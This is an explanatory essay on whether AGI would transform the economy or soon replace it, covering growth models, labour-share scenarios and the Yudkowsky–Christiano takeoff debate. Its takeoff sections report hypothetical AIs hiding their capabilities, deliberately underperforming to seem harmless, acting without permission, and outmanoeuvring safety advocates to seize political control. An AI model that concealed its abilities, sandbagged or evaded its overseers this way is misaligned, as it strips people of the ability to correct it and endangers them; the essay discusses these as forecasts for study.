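# Would AGI transform the economy for long, or soon replace it?

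## What it means to transform the economy and what it means to replace it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the work capable adults do. Economists who take the prospect seriously compare it with the Industrial Revolution or with something larger. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, which opens the volume from a September 2025 Stanford conference, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek write that a move from scarce to abundant intelligence may be the biggest economic change in human history.

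People agree much less about what would come after. If machines can do all the work, the changed economy might last for centuries, or it might last only a few years before production takes some form that doesn't need wages, shops or shareholders. People who argue about this often misunderstand each other because "AGI", "replace" and "temporary" each have several meanings, and a claim that is plausible under one meaning can be far-fetched under another.

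In ordinary use, "economy" means production and exchange coordinated through prices, property, firms and states, largely for human buyers. National accounting sets narrower rules. INSEE's *Production (national accounts)*, a definition from the French statistics office, counts an activity as production only if an "institutional unit" controls it and takes responsibility for it. An institutional unit is a household, a company, a government body or anything else that can own assets and make deals. Natural processes that no human influences or controls don't count, so fish farming is production but the growth of wild fish in the open ocean is not. The United Nations, in the production chapter of its 2025 System of National Accounts, adds that division of labour and gains from trade require output that one unit can supply to another.

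These rules are relevant to AGI, though they were not written with it in mind. If no person or institution controlled a continent of automated factories, INSEE's rule would treat it more like the wild fish than the farm, however much it made. If one decision-maker owned everything, there would be no other unit to supply. In both cases, physical production could be enormous and still lie outside what economists normally study.

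Transformation is a large change in what an economy produces, how and by whom, while prices, property and exchange survive. Replacement is the end of that system, or of people's part in it. Great abundance does not by itself turn transformation into replacement. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) points out that production could no longer depend on human labour while energy, land, minerals and computing hardware stayed scarce, and prices would still reflect that scarcity.

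### AGI and superintelligence

Definitions of AGI require quite different levels of ability. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and proposes measuring them with the kinds of tests psychologists give people. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, requires only the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They add that the first system to reach that level will already be superhuman at many things, because today's models are.

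*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that the word "cognitive" in a definition of AGI by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, seems to leave out physical tasks such as moving around. This may be a minor omission for a theory of mind, but it is a big one for the economy, since a system that passes every written exam but cannot wire a house leaves electricians in work. The question of whether machines could take over the economy therefore requires the demanding version of AGI, which covers research, running companies and, through robots, physical work.

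Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Genewein and colleagues set an unusually concrete bar for it. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and it must finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. They also stress that physics and the theory of computation would still limit such a system.

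The prediction that wages would fall to the cost of running a machine requires only AGI, provided the machines are cheap and plentiful. Superintelligence is needed for the prediction that one system would plan all production and have no reason to trade, which usually also assumes that the system has no rival. So an economist who says that markets would survive AGI and a forecaster who says that superintelligence would end them may disagree only about how many years separate AGI from superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues suspect that the picture of one great step at AGI is wrong, and that a series of transformations may be more apt.

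A third term, common among economists, is "transformative AI", which is defined by outcomes rather than by what a system can do. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, defines it as AI that brings about a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, but in much less time. A system could meet a definition of AGI yet not become transformative for years, for example because it cost too much to run.

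### Five kinds of replacement

The mildest kind is worker replacement, in which machines do the paid work. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) distinguishes the share of tasks that AGI could perform from the share that firms actually hand over after considering costs, profits and the trouble of reorganising. Worker replacement can also leave people with some work to do. In a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, summarised by Agrawal and colleagues, people keep some role in production and wages may settle at the cost of the computing power needed to replicate a person's abilities, but the share of total income that goes to workers still approaches zero.

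In owner replacement, people stop mattering as buyers and owners. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) includes such a scenario, in which growth accelerates, the AI captures more and more of the economy, and the old human economy's share gradually vanishes. This need not make people poorer. If they keep exactly what they have while everything else grows a thousandfold, their share falls to about a tenth of one percent, and they have very little say over what the rest of the economy does.

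Market replacement means that one planner takes over from prices and trade. Friedrich Hayek made the classic argument against planning: knowledge about needs and costs is scattered among millions of people, and prices gather it better than any central office could. According to Agrawal and colleagues, Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue that AI able to collect and process such knowledge could give central planning the advantage. Participants in forum debates go further and ask why a superintelligence would want an economy at all. A planner might work for human benefit, in which case people could live very well without markets. Conversely, a market could be busy without any human customers if it were made up of AI agents, which Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, in the same volume, describe as economic actors in their own right.

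Machine independence is different because it is an ability, which machines could gain without changing anyone's position. AI is independent, or self-sufficient, if it could use its robots, factories and power plants to maintain and multiply itself after all humans were gone. People might own self-sufficient machines for generations, much as they own forests that would grow without them.

The economy could also end because humanity goes extinct, and this could happen before machines can operate without people. An engineered disease could kill everyone while data centres still relied on human technicians, and the machines would stop soon afterwards. If extinction came after machines could maintain themselves, they might carry on and even trade with one another.

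Worker replacement can be complete without any of the other four kinds of replacement happening. Suppose a country produces 100 units of goods a year, of which workers receive 60 as wages and the owners of land, buildings and companies receive 40. After AGI arrives, output rises to 1,000 and nobody earns a wage. All 1,000 units go to shareholders, who are all human, and the country still has shops, taxes, a stock exchange and courts that enforce contracts. Whether the citizens are happy about this depends on who holds the shares. If everyone holds the same number, each person receives ten times the old average income. But if one person in a hundred holds them all, the rest live on gifts, savings or welfare payments. If the AI systems themselves acquired the shares, that would be owner replacement, though the stock exchange might operate as before.

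Economists have modelled a less tidy version of the country with human shareholders. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) takes one of its scenarios from work by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which full automation takes 20 years. Wages grow slightly at first, then collapse before automation is complete. This is a disaster for the labour market, even though output settles into growth of 18 percent a year, a spectacular boom by the standards of growth economics.

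### Output, the labour share and doubling times

Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of output, is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. "Real" GDP removes the effect of inflation. World output is roughly the sum of GDP over all countries. GDP is designed for economies with markets, because statisticians need prices to add up goods and services as different as steel and haircuts. Even in those economies, it misses free digital goods, according to work by Diane Coyle and John Poquiz that Agrawal and colleagues cite. For a fully planned machine civilisation, energy use or the number of robots would probably be a better measure of output.

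The labour share is the part of total income that goes to workers as wages, and it can move in the opposite direction from the level of wages. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents three scenarios up to 2030, without assigning them probabilities or including rapid progress in robotics. In the extreme scenario, the labour share drops from 60 to 45 percent, while GDP ends up 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI. Workers as a group then receive almost the same total as they would have without AI, assuming the labour share would otherwise have stayed at 60 percent. If GDP without AI is 100, they receive 45 percent of 132, or a little over 59, instead of 60. But wages in office and professional jobs fall 11.5 percent below what they would have been without AI, while wages in all other jobs rise 34 percent above it, and nearly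 one in five office and professional workers is unemployed.

Growth rates are easier to grasp as doubling times. If output grows by a fraction *g* each year, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 23 years | 1.3 |
| 15% | about 5 years | 4 |
| 18% | about 4.2 years | 5.2 |
| 30% | about 2.6 years | 13.8 |
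| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 |

The growth rate in the top row is close to the average of the industrial age. Growth reaches 15 percent in 2030 in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, and it is 18 percent in Korinek and Suh's model. Writers on AI commonly call growth of 30 percent or more "explosive". Brynjolfsson and colleagues list that figure among the possible markers of transformative AI, but they treat it as one indicator among many and expect no sharp boundary at any single number. A high growth rate does not show which of the five kinds of replacement has taken place. The country with the human shareholders and the country with the AI shareholders could have identical rows in the table.

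### Two meanings of "temporary"

Every past economic order was eventually replaced, even feudal agriculture, which lasted for centuries. Someone who says that the economy after AGI would be temporary must therefore mean that it would be short, and there are two ways to measure that.

One measure is calendar time, which is what matters to a person with a mortgage or a government that wants to write a law on the ownership of AI companies. Three years is less than a parliamentary term in many countries and about as long as it takes to train for a new trade.

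The other is the amount of change that fits into the period. Suppose output doubled three times in those three years, an eightfold rise. At 3 percent a year, the same rise takes about 70 years. Growth in output may understate the change, because machines can think faster than people. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Agrawal and colleagues explain as millions of systems that each work 10 to 100 times faster than any human. Each system would then do 10 to 100 years of thinking in one calendar year. Not everything would speed up, since concrete would take just as long to set and a five-year medical trial would still take five years.

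Three years could be enough time for new industries, new kinds of contract, and perhaps several generations of firms to appear. Someone looking back might reasonably call those years an economic era. A period could also last thirty years with growth barely above the old rate before anything more dramatic happened. The statement "AGI will transform the economy only briefly" would be true of the three eventful years if we measure by time, but doubtful if we measure by how much changed. Many disputes about whether the transformation or the replacement is the main event depend on which measure the speaker has in mind.

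### Four views

Ruan's survey of growth models finds that the paths they predict for output after AGI depend heavily on their assumptions. Writers who start from different assumptions have reached four broad expectations.

Some think that superintelligence would follow AGI within a few years, and that production would then continue without markets or human workers, and possibly without humans. Others expect explosive growth in a still recognisable economy, with prices, property and human owners. A third group expects a machine economy to gradually take over one function after another until the human part is too small to matter. A more conservative camp expects slower change that leaves the human economy in place, because some tasks are bottlenecks that limit the growth of output however abundant everything else becomes.

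## The view that the economy ends soon after AGI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years. He expects the economy to look fairly ordinary until AI kills everyone, so AGI would have little chance to transform it. His forecast combines the most drastic kinds of replacement, because humanity goes extinct and machines that no longer need people carry on without markets.

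Yudkowsky explained what this implies for economic growth in a chat transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He first comments line by line on "Takeoff Speeds", a 2018 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, and then argues with Christiano. In this field, "takeoff" means the transition from AI having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one.

### The chain of premises

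The forecast assumes that AGI would soon lead to superintelligence. Yudkowsky imagines a program that thinks about as generally as a person. Unlike a person, it can grow a hundred times larger if its owners add a hundred times as many chips, and it can run some thoughts ten thousand times as fast. The program may then have more brainpower than went into designing it, so it could design something smarter still. People disagree widely about how strong this feedback would be.

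The next premise is that a superintelligence would gain more from its own research and construction than from selling services. People sell things because they need what other people make. Suppose a system could earn a billion dollars a month by writing software and spend the money on factories that take three years to build. If it could instead design microscopic machines that assemble whatever it wants, the billion would be of little use. Yudkowsky expects something like these machines, which he calls nanosystems. Without some very fast way to build things, a superintelligence would still need chip plants, power stations and the people who run them, and it would have to pay those people or force them to work. Rivals might also give it reasons to trade.

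Yudkowsky also argues that such a system would need neither customers nor permission. He thinks the time it takes to get approval for new things is the main limit on growth in rich countries. Researchers can design a vaccine in a day and then wait years for permission to sell it. Flawless machine translation would not remove the legal barriers to trade and migration. A safe self-driving car could exist for years before regulators let it on the road. An AI that acts without asking would avoid the obstacles that slow down an AI whose owners want to sell something. So he can expect the same technology to produce very little growth and then a sudden catastrophe.

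Concealment would make the economy's end more abrupt. A system that could hide only 95 percent of what it was doing would do nothing suspicious, because it would expect its operators to catch it, but one that could hide everything might act immediately. In Scott Alexander's blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), a hostile AI has an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months, and it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could kill everyone. Its best strategy is to seem harmless for a year, contributing less to the economy than it could, so growth would look disappointing during that time.

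If all these premises hold, the economy could grow normally until it suddenly ended. Predicting human extinction requires the further premise that nobody has learned to make such a system care about people, which Yudkowsky takes for granted. A superintelligence that faithfully served its owners might need customers just as little, so markets could disappear while people lived well.

### Growth at 5 percent until the end

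Christiano wrote in his essay that believers in a fast takeoff expected growth to jump from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent without stopping at 30. Yudkowsky replied that this wasn't his view. He expected growth to stay at 5 percent until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds", so it would never reach 3,000 percent.

Yudkowsky said later that night that he had quoted the 5 percent from memory. Christiano put world growth at 3 to 4 percent at the time, and mentioned a figure of 5.5 percent for 2006–2007. Output doubles in about 14 years at 5 percent and in about 20 years at 3.5 percent, but the difference doesn't affect Yudkowsky's argument that growth stays on its existing trend, whatever that is. He thinks that world output tends to return to its trend after a disturbance, but that an AI building a nanosystem could depart from the trend without anything pushing it back. The three seconds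 are also inexact, since elsewhere in the conversation he allows for scenarios in which Christiano could concede six months before the end.

His view allows for AI to make a lot of money. He could imagine AI companions becoming a hundred-billion-dollar industry, or a trillion-dollar AI business in some niche that escaped regulators for long enough, as Bitcoin had. World output is roughly $100 trillion, so a trillion dollars a year would be about 1 percent of it and hard to see in the growth figures. He even accepted that AI might push world growth to 10 percent, though he said this would look much more like Christiano's forecast coming true than his own.

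*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* plots human extinction on the same chart as four growth scenarios for world GDP per head up to 2050. If Yudkowsky is right, GDP per head would follow its historical trend until extinction, and nobody could tell from the GDP statistics that extinction was coming.

### The argument with Christiano

Christiano agrees that AI will probably make growth explosive at some point, and he takes the danger of catastrophe seriously. But he argues that merely very powerful AI will come before incredibly powerful AI, and will have changed the world a great deal by then.

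Yudkowsky answered that an earlier version always exists but often has almost none of the effect. Chimpanzees have most of what goes into a human brain but far less than a tenth of humanity's impact. A nuclear pile dies down if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones and runs away if each leads to 1.001. Christiano replied that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for making technology, so large improvements were left unused. AI companies do select for usefulness, he argued, and would pick up such improvements early. Yudkowsky thought this missed what the example shows about minds. Evolution added only a modest number of genes to something like a chimpanzee and got an animal that can build nuclear plants, so a small change in design must sometimes bring a huge gain in generality.

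Alexander compares Christiano's picture of evolution to a company that makes brilliant products for years before it opens a sales department. Its sales then leap, but only because it had neglected something obvious. Alexander came to think that the chimpanzee comparison should count for little. That seems fair, because one case with a plausible special explanation can show that a leap is possible but not that it is likely.

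Christiano's other main argument is that investors would fund less powerful AI first. If someone can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have raised half as much to train one that would merely transform it, and earned six months of enormous profits. By the time AI becomes dangerous, he expects the industry to have spent trillions of dollars on research, with so many firms at work that none can suddenly get far ahead. He isn't much troubled by AlphaGo, the DeepMind program whose strength at Go surprised many people, because he thinks such jumps happen when a large laboratory enters a field where individual programmers had led progress.

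Yudkowsky doubted that the dangerous system would come from the part of the field where most people were working. He pointed out that the Wright brothers built their aeroplane while most of the money in transport went elsewhere, and that no slightly weaker atomic bomb existed a year before the first one. He thought a trillion dollars could flow into AI while a small team with an odd prototype made the crucial discovery. Christiano replied that if a system could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, an earlier one could have done it in a month, and would have reached superintelligence first.

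Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much regulators can hold back. Christiano listed things that AI could help to produce without radical changes to the law: factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. Some governments might refuse, but he thought it unlikely that the whole world would. Yudkowsky pointed out that the whole developed world refuses open borders, even though he believes they would make it far richer.

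Christiano repeatedly asked for predictions that could prove one of them wrong before the end of the world, but they found few. Yudkowsky said he couldn't justify being very surprised if Codex, then OpenAI's new coding assistant, stagnated for five years, or if it improved dramatically in two and programmers everywhere adopted it. They discussed a year of 10 percent world growth, which Christiano thought very likely to come before any catastrophe. Months later, they recorded different odds on an AI winning gold at the mathematical olympiad. Yudkowsky later said that he expected business as usual until the world abruptly started to end, while Christiano expected smooth growth to lead smoothly to the end of the world.

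This makes Yudkowsky's view hard to test. Ordinary growth today can't count in its favour, because almost everyone else predicted that too. Alexander also objects that the view requires an oddly specific path, in which AI helps researchers a little, then further progress brings almost no extra help, and then superintelligence arrives. He judged the debate by other people's opinions afterwards, and found that most still favoured Christiano but that opinion had shifted towards Yudkowsky. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus lowered their probability for Christiano's side by about 4 points after the debate, to 69 percent.

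### The doubling test

The Metaculus question used a test from "Takeoff Speeds". A takeoff is slow if world output doubles within a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. A four-year doubling means average growth of about 19 percent a year, so in a slow takeoff the world goes through a period of very fast growth before an even faster one. Yudkowsky was willing to argue on these terms, provided that an AI consuming the solar system within days counted as the one-year doubling. He was sure that no four-year doubling would come before it.

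In *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), the research group AI Impacts looked for the same pattern on any timescale in estimates of world output since prehistory. It found two apparent cases in which output doubled without an earlier doubling in four times the period. Output doubled in the thousand years after 4000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also seems to have doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the time farming began, with no doubling in the previous 24,000 years.

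So a fast takeoff in this sense would have precedents, but only in the period with the worst data. For the older case, AI Impacts had to extrapolate from growth so slow that a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years. Christiano had meant the threshold to exceed any historical precedent. He later accepted that it didn't, though he suspects better data would make the ancient accelerations look more gradual.

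Christiano explained how the test works in a reply to the forum post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output. If human output stays fixed at 1 and AI output triples every year, the numbers are as follows.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/81 | 1.01 | – |
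| 1 | 1/27 | 1.04 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 1/9 | 1.11 | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

AI growth alone nearly doubles total output over the first four years, and growth in human output of less than 1 percent a year completes the doubling. Total output then doubles again in a single year, so this takeoff barely counts as slow. If AI output quadrupled every year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI output was about half of human output. At that point the economy would be only about two thirds larger than four years earlier, even with human output growing at 3 percent a year, so the takeoff would count as fast.

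The tripling example might not seem slow to people living through it. In year 1 AI adds 2.4 percent to growth, which a government could mistake for ordinary strong growth, and four years later output doubles. The original post similarly argues that AI could develop gradually for a long time without a major effect on GDP until it was nearly powerful enough to transform everything.

Christiano gave several reasons why reality might be slower than the example, including that people and AI would partly complement each other and that new computers and experiments take time however many AI researchers there are. But AI might also be concentrated in AI research, where the equivalent of a few million workers could speed up progress long before AI matched billions of workers elsewhere. In his essay he put the chance of a fast takeoff by this test at 30 percent, and in the later reply he raised it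 to 40 or 50 percent. Most of that probability was for takeoffs that would barely count as fast, though, and he gave scenarios as abrupt as Yudkowsky's less than a 10 percent chance. A takeoff that passed the test would therefore be little evidence of which of them had been right.

### Losing control before growth speeds up

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) argues against using world output to track the danger from AI. Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thinks the important event is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce that danger. It might come years before economic growth speeds up.

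Progress in AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but perhaps through different abilities and after different delays. To speed up the world economy, companies have to design and test products, build factories and compete with established firms. They also need AI that is cheaper than the workers it replaces. Gaining political power might require much less. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace an accountant, but it could control a political faction from behind the scenes. It might only need to persuade the authorities that its safety measures had worked, and many respected people would probably already be telling them so.

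Kokotajlo lists other routes to the same result. Propaganda tools might ruin public debate about AI, or AI might help many more groups build weapons that could destroy civilisation. In a cold war, the great powers might keep their best systems out of the economy. Research tools might also improve so fast that someone invents something disastrous before the useful inventions of a few years earlier reach the market. He calls the list a brainstorm and accepts that the point of no return could also come years after growth accelerates.

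Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, yet world economic growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. A commenter on the forum copy of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objected that growth was already rising by 1700. Kokotajlo conceded that the GDP of the most advanced countries would be a better measure than the world total, but thought that most of his argument still held. The example shows that conquest can come before an economic boom, but it is weaker evidence about speed, since the Europeans took around two centuries.

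Another argument for expecting growth first is that there are many more ways to be useful than ways to seize control. Kokotajlo answers that a visible acceleration might require machines to take over something like 30 percent of human tasks, and that by then they could probably cause at least one kind of irreversible loss. Christiano wasn't persuaded. He expected AI to shorten product development so much that useful systems would reach the economy months or years before far better ones existed.

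In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a government and a technology company build an AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It outmanoeuvres the people who want stricter safeguards, and the point of no return passes. But the system is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so world output later doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. The takeoff is therefore slow by Christiano's test, even though people lost control before the boom began. The scenario also distinguishes Kokotajlo's claim from Yudkowsky's, because the economy continues after people lose control and grows faster than ever.

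### Keeping AGI in-house

Growth could also stay ordinary if the first company to build AGI doesn't sell it. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, the developers have an AI work on improving itself, get excited by the results and give it ten times as much computing time while they debate whether to tell anyone. Others who expect a short transition argue that if an AGI can speed up AI research, selling access to it gives competitors the same advantage, and that chips used to serve customers can't also run experiments. Outsiders might not see AGI until technology appeared that only a superintelligence could have designed.

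Competition makes it harder to hoard AI. If one country hoarded its AI and another used its own throughout its economy, the second would have far more money for chips and research. Christiano thought the hoarder would need a very large lead to stay ahead, and put the chance of this kind of hoarding at perhaps 5 percent. His argument is weaker if money can't buy much progress, for example because the best researchers refuse to leave their project or chipmakers have nothing left to sell. It is also weaker if releasing a system teaches rivals how to copy it.

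Developers also have to pay for their computers. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Christiano expects investment so large that it would probably come with trillions of dollars in revenue, which would be visible in the economy. But he also expects much of the money to come from investors hoping for future profits, and patient investors would let a company keep its best system off the market for a while.

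Even a secretive company would probably have sold weaker systems for years before it built AGI. Yudkowsky grants that someone might earn a lot from superhuman translation for six months, but doesn't think this would change the outcome. A company can also sell last year's model while its newest one does research. The faster AI improves, the more capability the company can hide this way. If AI output triples every year, a system six months ahead of the public one can do about 1.7 times as much. If AI research accelerated until output grew a hundredfold every year, a system six months ahead could do ten times as much.

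## The view that the economy grows explosively and remains an economy

Yudkowsky expects growth to stay ordinary until the economy ends. Some economists who take AGI just as seriously think full automation would make output grow many times faster than it ever has, in an economy that still has wages, interest rates, investors and owners. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, survey the models behind this view. They think very fast growth and a collapsing labour share will probably arrive at some point, but they give no date or probability. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has tried to estimate how fast the next economy would double and how long it would last.

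### Why automation would speed up growth

A bakery needs ovens and bakers. If the owner spends all the profits on new ovens, most of them will soon stand idle for lack of bakers. Similarly, an economy can turn its savings into more machines but not into more workers, because population grows slowly however much people save. Rich countries have kept growing because technology has made each worker roughly 2 percent more productive every year.

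If a machine could also do the baker's job, people could use their savings to buy machine bakers as well as ovens. The economy could then produce everything that production needs except land and raw materials, and people could reinvest the output.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below one for machines and workers, a shortage of workers limits what extra machines can produce, and growth from machines alone gradually stops. Trammell and Korinek put today's value at no more than one. If AI raised it far enough above one, output could keep growing even with a fixed number of workers and no further improvement in technology. The machines wouldn't have to be perfect substitutes for people. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the threshold may lie anywhere above one, depending on the rest of the model.

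Perfect substitution is the easiest case to calculate. Output is then

Y = AK + BL,

where K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B are what each machine and each worker produces. If we measure output in machines, A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Suppose the economy reinvests a fraction *s* of its output and a fraction *d* of its machines wears out each year. Once machines do nearly all the work, output grows at a rate of *sA* − *d*.

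In an economy that reinvests half its output and loses 5 percent of its machines a year, output grows by 5 percent a year if each machine can produce a fifth of its own value annually. That is fast but familiar. Growth reaches the explosive rate of 30 percent only if each machine can produce 70 percent of its own value in a year, or its full value in about 17 months. Full automation might therefore not cause explosive growth if the machines are expensive and slow.

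Faster growth also gives people a reason to improve the machines. If A rises, the growth rate rises too, and the number of robots might double in one year and triple in the next. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), which reviews arguments on both sides, finds that standard growth models generally predict explosive growth once AI can do most or all of the work people do. In some models, output becomes infinite on a particular date. That is physically impossible, so economists take it to mean that growth would accelerate strongly until something outside the model stopped it.

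Trammell and Korinek also argue, following a 2001 paper by Hanson, that explosive growth doesn't require machines to become cheaper. If somebody can build a machine that does any job at some fixed cost, rising wages will eventually make it worth buying. But if the machine cost $500,000 a year and wages started at $50,000 and rose by 2 percent a year, employers would wait about 116 years. So this argument supports the view that explosive growth will happen, but it would happen soon only if machines quickly became cheaper.

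### Restrepo's model

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Yale economist Pascual Restrepo gives the clearest account of how people would fit into such an economy. He begins with a list of every kind of valuable work. People can do each kind, and so can computers with enough computing power, or "compute". For physical work, compute includes the energy needed to run machines.

Restrepo says that we have AGI when every kind of work can be done with a finite, though possibly enormous, amount of compute. To the objection that a machine can never replace a therapist's human touch, he answers that enough compute could make up for it, for example by providing an AI therapist that knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour. That might take far too much compute to be practical, in which case the human therapist keeps the job. Restrepo's other main assumption is that the supply of compute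 keeps growing without limit.

He then divides work into two kinds. Work is a *bottleneck* if output can't keep growing unless people or computers do more of it, or unless its price rises without limit. Restrepo suggests energy production, logistics, science and national defence as examples. Work is *supplementary* if the economy can keep growing while the amount of it stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. This could include the arts, hospitality, and the work of judges and academic economists.

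His first result is that compute is eventually used for every bottleneck task, even though comparative advantage seems to favour leaving some of them to people. Comparative advantage is the principle that two parties gain from trade when their opportunity costs differ, even if one is better at everything. If only people did some of the bottleneck tasks, their output would stay the same while the computers' output kept expanding, so the people's tasks would limit growth. Moving some compute into those tasks would then raise output. People could still work on them, but growth would no longer depend on their work.

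The next result is that AGI changes how labour and compute combine. Before AGI they multiply each other, because each depends on the other, and afterwards they add together.

To see why, suppose that an economy of 100 people needs two kinds of work, planning and building, and that output is the square root of planning times building. The economy also has enough compute to do the work of 9,900 people. Before AGI, computers can plan but can't build, so all 100 people build. Output is √(9,900 × 100), or about 995. After AGI, computers can do both, so the economy can divide 10,000 workers' worth of labour and compute equally between planning and building. Output rises to 5,000. In general, output after AGI is half the sum of labour and compute.

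| | No computers | Computers can only plan | Computers can do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 50 | 995 | 5,000 |
| Wage per person | 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Total wages | 50 | 497 | 50 |
| Labour share | 100% | 50% | 1% |

In the middle column, another computer makes every builder more valuable, because the builders have more plans to carry out. In the last column, another computer adds half a unit of output but doesn't raise wages. A worker now earns exactly what the compute that could replace them would earn. Wages stay above zero because compute that builds a house can't plan a railway at the same time, so a person who builds the house frees that compute to plan the railway.

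The labour share is 1 percent because, with 99 machine workers for every person, people contribute one hundredth of the total. If compute doubles, their share falls to about half a percent, and it keeps falling towards zero as compute grows. Supplementary work doesn't stop this fall. People might go on being judges and musicians, but if they earned more than automating their work would cost, somebody would automate it.

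Reaching 99 workers per person might take about 14 years if the stock of AI chips keeps growing at its recent pace. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. The stock of these chips has doubled about every ten months for six years, and it would have to double another 16 times to provide 99 workers per person in a world of 8 billion people. The estimate assumes that the brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> computations a second. Restrepo cites a range of 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup>, and the top of that range would add about eight years. Chip factories and power plants would have to keep up throughout, and the calculation leaves out the robots.

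Restrepo argues that workers as a group would still earn at least as much as before AGI, by which he means in an economy with no compute at all. They could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so nobody could hire them for less. The argument can fail if they have to compete with machines for land or energy, though he expects AGI to make those more plentiful. The workers in the table earn as much as they would have if nobody had invented computers, but a tenth of what they earned just before computers could build.

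Such a sudden fall happens when compute is plentiful and automation is held back by a lack of better algorithms. Each discovery then lets computers take over a task immediately, and wages can jump up or down. If compute is scarce instead, computers take over work gradually, and total wages rise throughout the transition. The economy could therefore reach the same final state through a long boom for workers or through a series of shocks.

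Restrepo finds no growth explosion in his model, even when computers also do the science. Research makes output grow faster than compute. If compute grows by 20 percent a year, for instance, output might grow by 30 percent. But that rate stays constant, because Restrepo assumes that compute grows at a fixed pace. If people spent part of the growing output on chips, compute would grow faster too, and each increase would help pay for the next.

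He also assumes that markets survive. In his model, competition leads people and firms to use labour and compute in the way that maximises output, but a perfectly informed planner who wanted to maximise output would use them the same way. So the model gives a good reason to think that compute would remain scarce and valuable after AGI, but not that separate owners would still buy and sell it.

### When growth would be explosive

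Trammell and Korinek, who published a version of their survey in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026, find that automating production would speed up growth under almost any standard assumptions, but that automating only research might not.

Their measure for research is how much technology improves when research effort doubles. Estimates for the whole economy suggest that doubling the effort eventually gives about a third of a doubling in technology. Suppose AI does all the research while people remain essential for production. A doubling of technology then doubles output, which pays for twice as much research, which yields another third of a doubling, then a ninth, and so on. The total comes to one and a half doublings, so the feedback helps but soon fades. If the measure were above one, each round would be larger than the last and growth would explode.

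The estimates vary widely. One that allows for a decline in the average ability of researchers gives three fifths instead of a third. In semiconductors the figure may be around five, and in AI software it seems to be above one. So research on chips and software might set off explosive growth even if research in general would not. But the estimates for these industries are probably too high, because they assume that discoveries made elsewhere contributed nothing. Progress might also depend on experiments that researchers have to do one after another, or on practical experience that accumulates only as the economy grows.

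Competition could slow research too. A company invests in a new product because it expects to profit until a rival makes something better. If automated laboratories released improvements every week, each inventor might have only a week to recover the cost, and few would invest. This obstacle exists only if firms compete for profits, so an economy that kept its markets could grow more slowly than one with a single planner.

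The conditions for explosive growth are much easier to meet when machines can do both research and production. Better technology raises output directly, and some of the extra output goes into building more machines, which raise output again. Trammell and Korinek find that growth then explodes whether the returns to research are high or low, as long as nothing else is scarce.

Natural resources are scarce, but they account for less than 5 percent of income today. In one of the survey's models, long-run growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income that goes to whatever the economy can't accumulate. Today that is mainly labour, which earns about two thirds of income, so progress of 1 percent a year gives growth of 1.5 percent. If machines replaced workers and the only fixed input were resources with a 5 percent share, the same progress would give growth of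 20 percent. If machines also did the research, growth would accelerate from there.

Growth might not accelerate forever. Energy and materials could become harder to replace, and their owners would then take a larger share of income. Trammell and Korinek expect growth to accelerate for a substantial period before these constraints slow it. If they are right, the explosion would be temporary, and the economy would still have prices and owners afterward.

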